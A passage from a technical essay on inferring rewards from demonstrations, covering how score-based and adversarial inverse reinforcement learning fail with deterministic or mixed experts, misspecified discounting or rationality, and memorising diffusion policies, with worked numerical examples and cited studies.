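A scripted controller always takes the same action μ in a given state, so its actions have no ordinary density until training adds noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the learned score at action a is −(a − μ)/σ², and the curvature of the inferred reward at temperature 1 is 1/σ². This curvature is 100 for σ = 0.1 and 10,000 for σ = 0.01, so the inferred stakes depend only on the engineer's choice of σ and are the same whether the controller is threading a needle or waving.

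In the maximum-entropy model, an expert whose behaviour never varies has a temperature of zero. The identity multiplies this zero by an infinite score, so the product is indeterminate.

AIRL has the same difficulty because its f would have to be infinite at the controller's action. The height f actually reaches depends on how smooth the network is and how long it trains. A deterministic expert can still reveal trade-offs when its choices change with the situation. A driver who pays a toll to save ten minutes, but not to save five, shows upper and lower limits on how much they value a minute. Amin and Singh use this kind of evidence when they vary the environment of a perfectly optimal expert.

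### Several people in one dataset

Robot datasets often combine demonstrations from several people. Suppose one person likes to hold the gripper 1 cm to the left of a cup and another 1 cm to the right. Each is soft-optimal with a standard deviation of 1 cm and a temperature of 1. If they contribute equally, the score of the combined recordings is

score(a) = −a + tanh(a)

where a is the position relative to the cup. The inferred value is highest at the centre, which neither person prefers, and it is almost flat around it. Moving from the centre to 1 cm on the right costs only 0.07 according to the blend. In fact the move costs the first person 1.5 and gains the second 0.5, an average loss of 0.5. The method has mistaken disagreement for indifference.

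The blend also depends on how often each person visits each state. If the second person makes nine out of ten visits to a shelf, the inferred preference there shifts to the right, although neither person's preferences have changed. The resulting reward may not match either person's aims. AIRL learns the same blend, because its ideal reward is the logarithm of the same combined density.

Recording who gave each demonstration lets researchers fit a separate model to each person. It also lets them test whether a person is soft-optimal, because a soft-optimal expert makes a fresh random choice at every visit to a state, whereas a person who prefers the left will keep choosing it.

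### Which errors a reward learner survives

In their work on misspecification, Skalse and Abate study how far an expert may depart from the assumed model of choice before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for the most common models, and these conditions apply to both score-based and adversarial methods.

A wrong temperature only rescales the reward, but a wrong discount factor can lead an agent that uses the inferred reward to choose badly. In the turnstile example, where the toll is 5.1 and each step of waiting carries a penalty of 2.8, an observer who knows the toll but assumes γ = 0.5 instead of 0.9 infers a waiting penalty of 4.8. If the toll later fell to 4 and a free gate would open one step later, an agent using this estimate would pay the toll to avoid a penalty of only 2.8.

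Small departures from the model can also cause large errors, because a slight change in a small probability can change its logarithm a lot. Suppose an operator presses the wrong one of two buttons 1% of the time through inattention, whatever the consequences. The inferred loss is α · log 99, or about 4.6α, whether the wrong button wastes a second or destroys the robot. With continuous actions, occasional stray movements make the tails of the density nearly flat, so the score there is close to zero and a disastrous movement looks little worse than a poor one.

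False beliefs cause another kind of error. A driver who wrongly thinks the road is icy drives slowly, and an observer may conclude that the driver enjoys driving slowly. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the expert's reward and beliefs together. Because a high reward and a falsely optimistic belief can have the same effect on behaviour, they add a prior on how accurate the expert's beliefs are. They model the expert as soft-optimal, as score-based methods do, and relate their training procedure to adversarial ones.

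### Preferences that change with time

The standard discount weights, γᵗ, are exponential. Experiments suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has the weight 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising and 30 for enjoying the benefits. With k = 1, the plan to buy, exercise and enjoy is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys. After buying, exercising and enjoying is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home without exercising.

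Only exponential discounting rules out people changing their mind merely because time has passed. An observer who assumes it and sees someone pay for a membership they never use may conclude that the person enjoys paying. Another person with the same reward might foresee the change of mind and not buy the membership.

Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount future rewards non-exponentially, their behaviour does not, in general, contain enough information about the reward to determine the best policy, even if their discounting is modelled correctly. The result covers every IRL algorithm in this setting, including adversarial ones. It mostly concerns tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps.

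### Can behaviour alone separate values from irrationality?

An obvious response to these problems is to infer the expert's irrationality from the recordings as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this can't work without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward together with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. Any reward fits any behaviour if we choose the planner to match. For example, all of the following pairs fit a person's behaviour perfectly:

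- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that ignores rewards and simply produces the person's actions
- a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, with a planner that maximises immediate reward
- a reward of −1 for whatever the person does, with a planner that minimises immediate reward

More data won't help, because the argument already assumes complete knowledge of the person's behaviour. Whatever an agent does on the person's behalf, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes the agent's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

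When two theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A few extra instructions can turn any pair that fits the behaviour into one of those listed above, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than those. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few instructions, so a person's true reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

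If we set the temperature in the score identity to −1 instead of 1, the expert prefers the worst actions and the inferred Q changes sign. The score fits both descriptions equally well. AIRL also relies on the assumption that the temperature is positive.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of someone's values and biases is more complicated than the degenerate pairs, because it would have to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number influences what the person will pay for chocolate. One objection is that behaviour may come from something like a reward and a planner in the brain. The shortest description of the behaviour might then include both, and the realistic pair would need little extra information. Physicists successfully use simplicity in a similar way, to separate the laws of nature from the world's initial conditions. This objection weakens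 the conjecture, but it does not explain how simplicity could distinguish a reward from its opposite.

A better reply is to accept that some assumptions have to come from outside the data. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) compares these assumptions to labels in a dataset. One such assumption is that a red-faced person who shouts insults is probably angry and not enjoying it. According to the paper, writing a complete list by hand would be prohibitively complex.

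For narrow problems, a short list may be enough. An engineer could measure the tremor by asking each operator to hold the needle at a marked point, assuming that they are trying to do so. In the tremor example, subtracting the tremor variance of 0.04 from the recorded variance of 0.05 would leave 0.01 and give the correct curvature of 100. But a slightly higher tremor estimate of 0.045 would double the curvature to 200.

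*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that wrongly assuming a rational expert can be worse than learning nothing from the behaviour, whereas modelling the irrationality correctly can provide additional information about the reward. For example, how often a soft-optimal expert makes each mistake shows how much reward that mistake loses, which perfect behaviour would not show.

### Do diffusion policies learn a density?

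Even with a soft-optimal expert, the network may fail to learn the spread of the actions. Robot recordings rarely contain exactly the same observation twice, so each observation usually comes with a single action. The score that fits such data best has an explicit formula, which Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, use to control a robot without training a network. Leaving out a scaling factor, it is

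score(a) = (k(a) − a) / σ²

where k(a) is an average of the recorded actions, weighted towards those closest to a. If an observation has only one recorded action, k(a) is that action, and the formula is the same as for the scripted controller.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, argue that real diffusion policies behave much like this. They trained one on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different position. When the cup stood between these positions, the policy reproduced one of the recorded action sequences almost exactly instead of interpolating. It did so even when they replaced one camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog. A lookup table that used a trained image encoder to find the nearest recording also grasped the cup every time at the training positions. They caution that they tested only small datasets.

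Pure lookup does not explain every success. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) found in *Much Ado About Noising* that a nearest-neighbour policy hung a tool on a frame in at most 12% of attempts, while policies based on flow matching averaged 78%. Mishra and Manchester's formula, with some added smoothing, succeeded in 80% of attempts at fitting a nut onto a peg but only 29% of attempts at moving a can. A trained diffusion policy succeeded in 93% of attempts with the nut and 96% with the can.

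Pan and colleagues' other findings are more troubling for reward inference. They sampled many actions from flow policies in states where several choices seemed reasonable, and found no separate groups. In Push-T, all the samples went round the block on the same side, although Chi and colleagues had reported that their diffusion policy used both sides. Pan and colleagues also estimated the value of each sampled action by carrying it out and letting the policy finish the task. The best returns were spread evenly across the cluster. If the identity held for these policies and the task's reward, actions near the peak of the density should have done better. Pan and colleagues judged this from plots, so they could have missed a weak relation. Success at a task may also depend little on small differences between actions.

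A diffusion policy may need many samples, or several actions for each observation, to learn all the ways a demonstrator acts. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial task in which the demonstrator chose equally often among four groups of valid actions. With 1,000 samples and one action for each observation, the policy learned only one group per observation, even for new observations. With the same number of samples but 100 actions for each of 10 observations, it used all four groups evenly. With 100,000 samples, one action per observation was enough. For robots, they suggest returning to the same state and asking the demonstrator to act several times, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a real robot and a human demonstrator.

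Longer training can make memorisation worse. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, trained two diffusion policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations of a threading task. Their predictions for new observations first became more alike, then diverged as each policy fitted its own training data more closely. Late in training, the denoising error on unseen demonstrations rose at low noise levels, especially for unusual observations, while the error on the training data was still falling. In wider tests, the average success rate often kept improving after the policy had begun to lose rarer ways of succeeding. The checkpoint with the highest success rate can therefore have a worse low-noise score than an earlier one.

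### What memorisation does to an inferred value

Suppose that an expert's movements in some state average 3 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and that the only recorded movement there is 4 cm. With training noise of σ = 0.1 cm, a network that memorises this movement learns a score of −100(a − 4). Integrating this score gives 4 cm a value 50α higher than 3 cm, when 3 cm is actually better by 0.5α. The inferred value peaks in the wrong place, and its steepness again comes from the training noise.

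Recording more actions in each state helps a policy produce the right variety of actions, but does not immediately correct the slopes. If ten recorded movements lie about 0.3 cm apart, a score at σ = 0.01 cm still describes ten separate spikes. More noise would merge them into a smooth curve, but would also hide how precise the expert really is.

An energy function that has memorised the demonstrations can still train a capable robot, because it rewards an agent for acting as the expert did in the nearest recording, and this often works well in the original environment. EnergyFlow's success in training new agents on its energy therefore does not rule out memorisation.

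Adversarial methods can memorise too, since a classifier may learn to accept only the exact state-action pairs in the recordings. In Wang and colleagues' test, GAIL's classifier failed to recognise some expert pairs it had not seen. But a classifier need not be steep around each recorded action, and engineers can make it smoother by limiting its training. In score matching, the regression targets grow as the noise shrinks, so fitting them closely at low noise produces steep slopes around isolated recordings. Methods that infer values from the lowest noise levels are therefore especially prone to memorisation.

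Sun and colleagues' experiment suggests a check for either kind of method. Researchers could infer a reward separately from each half of the demonstrations and compare how the two rewards rank actions that appear in neither half. If the rankings differ, at least one reward reflects chance features of the half it was inferred from. Agreement would not rule out tremor or a shared bias, because these affect both halves in the same way.
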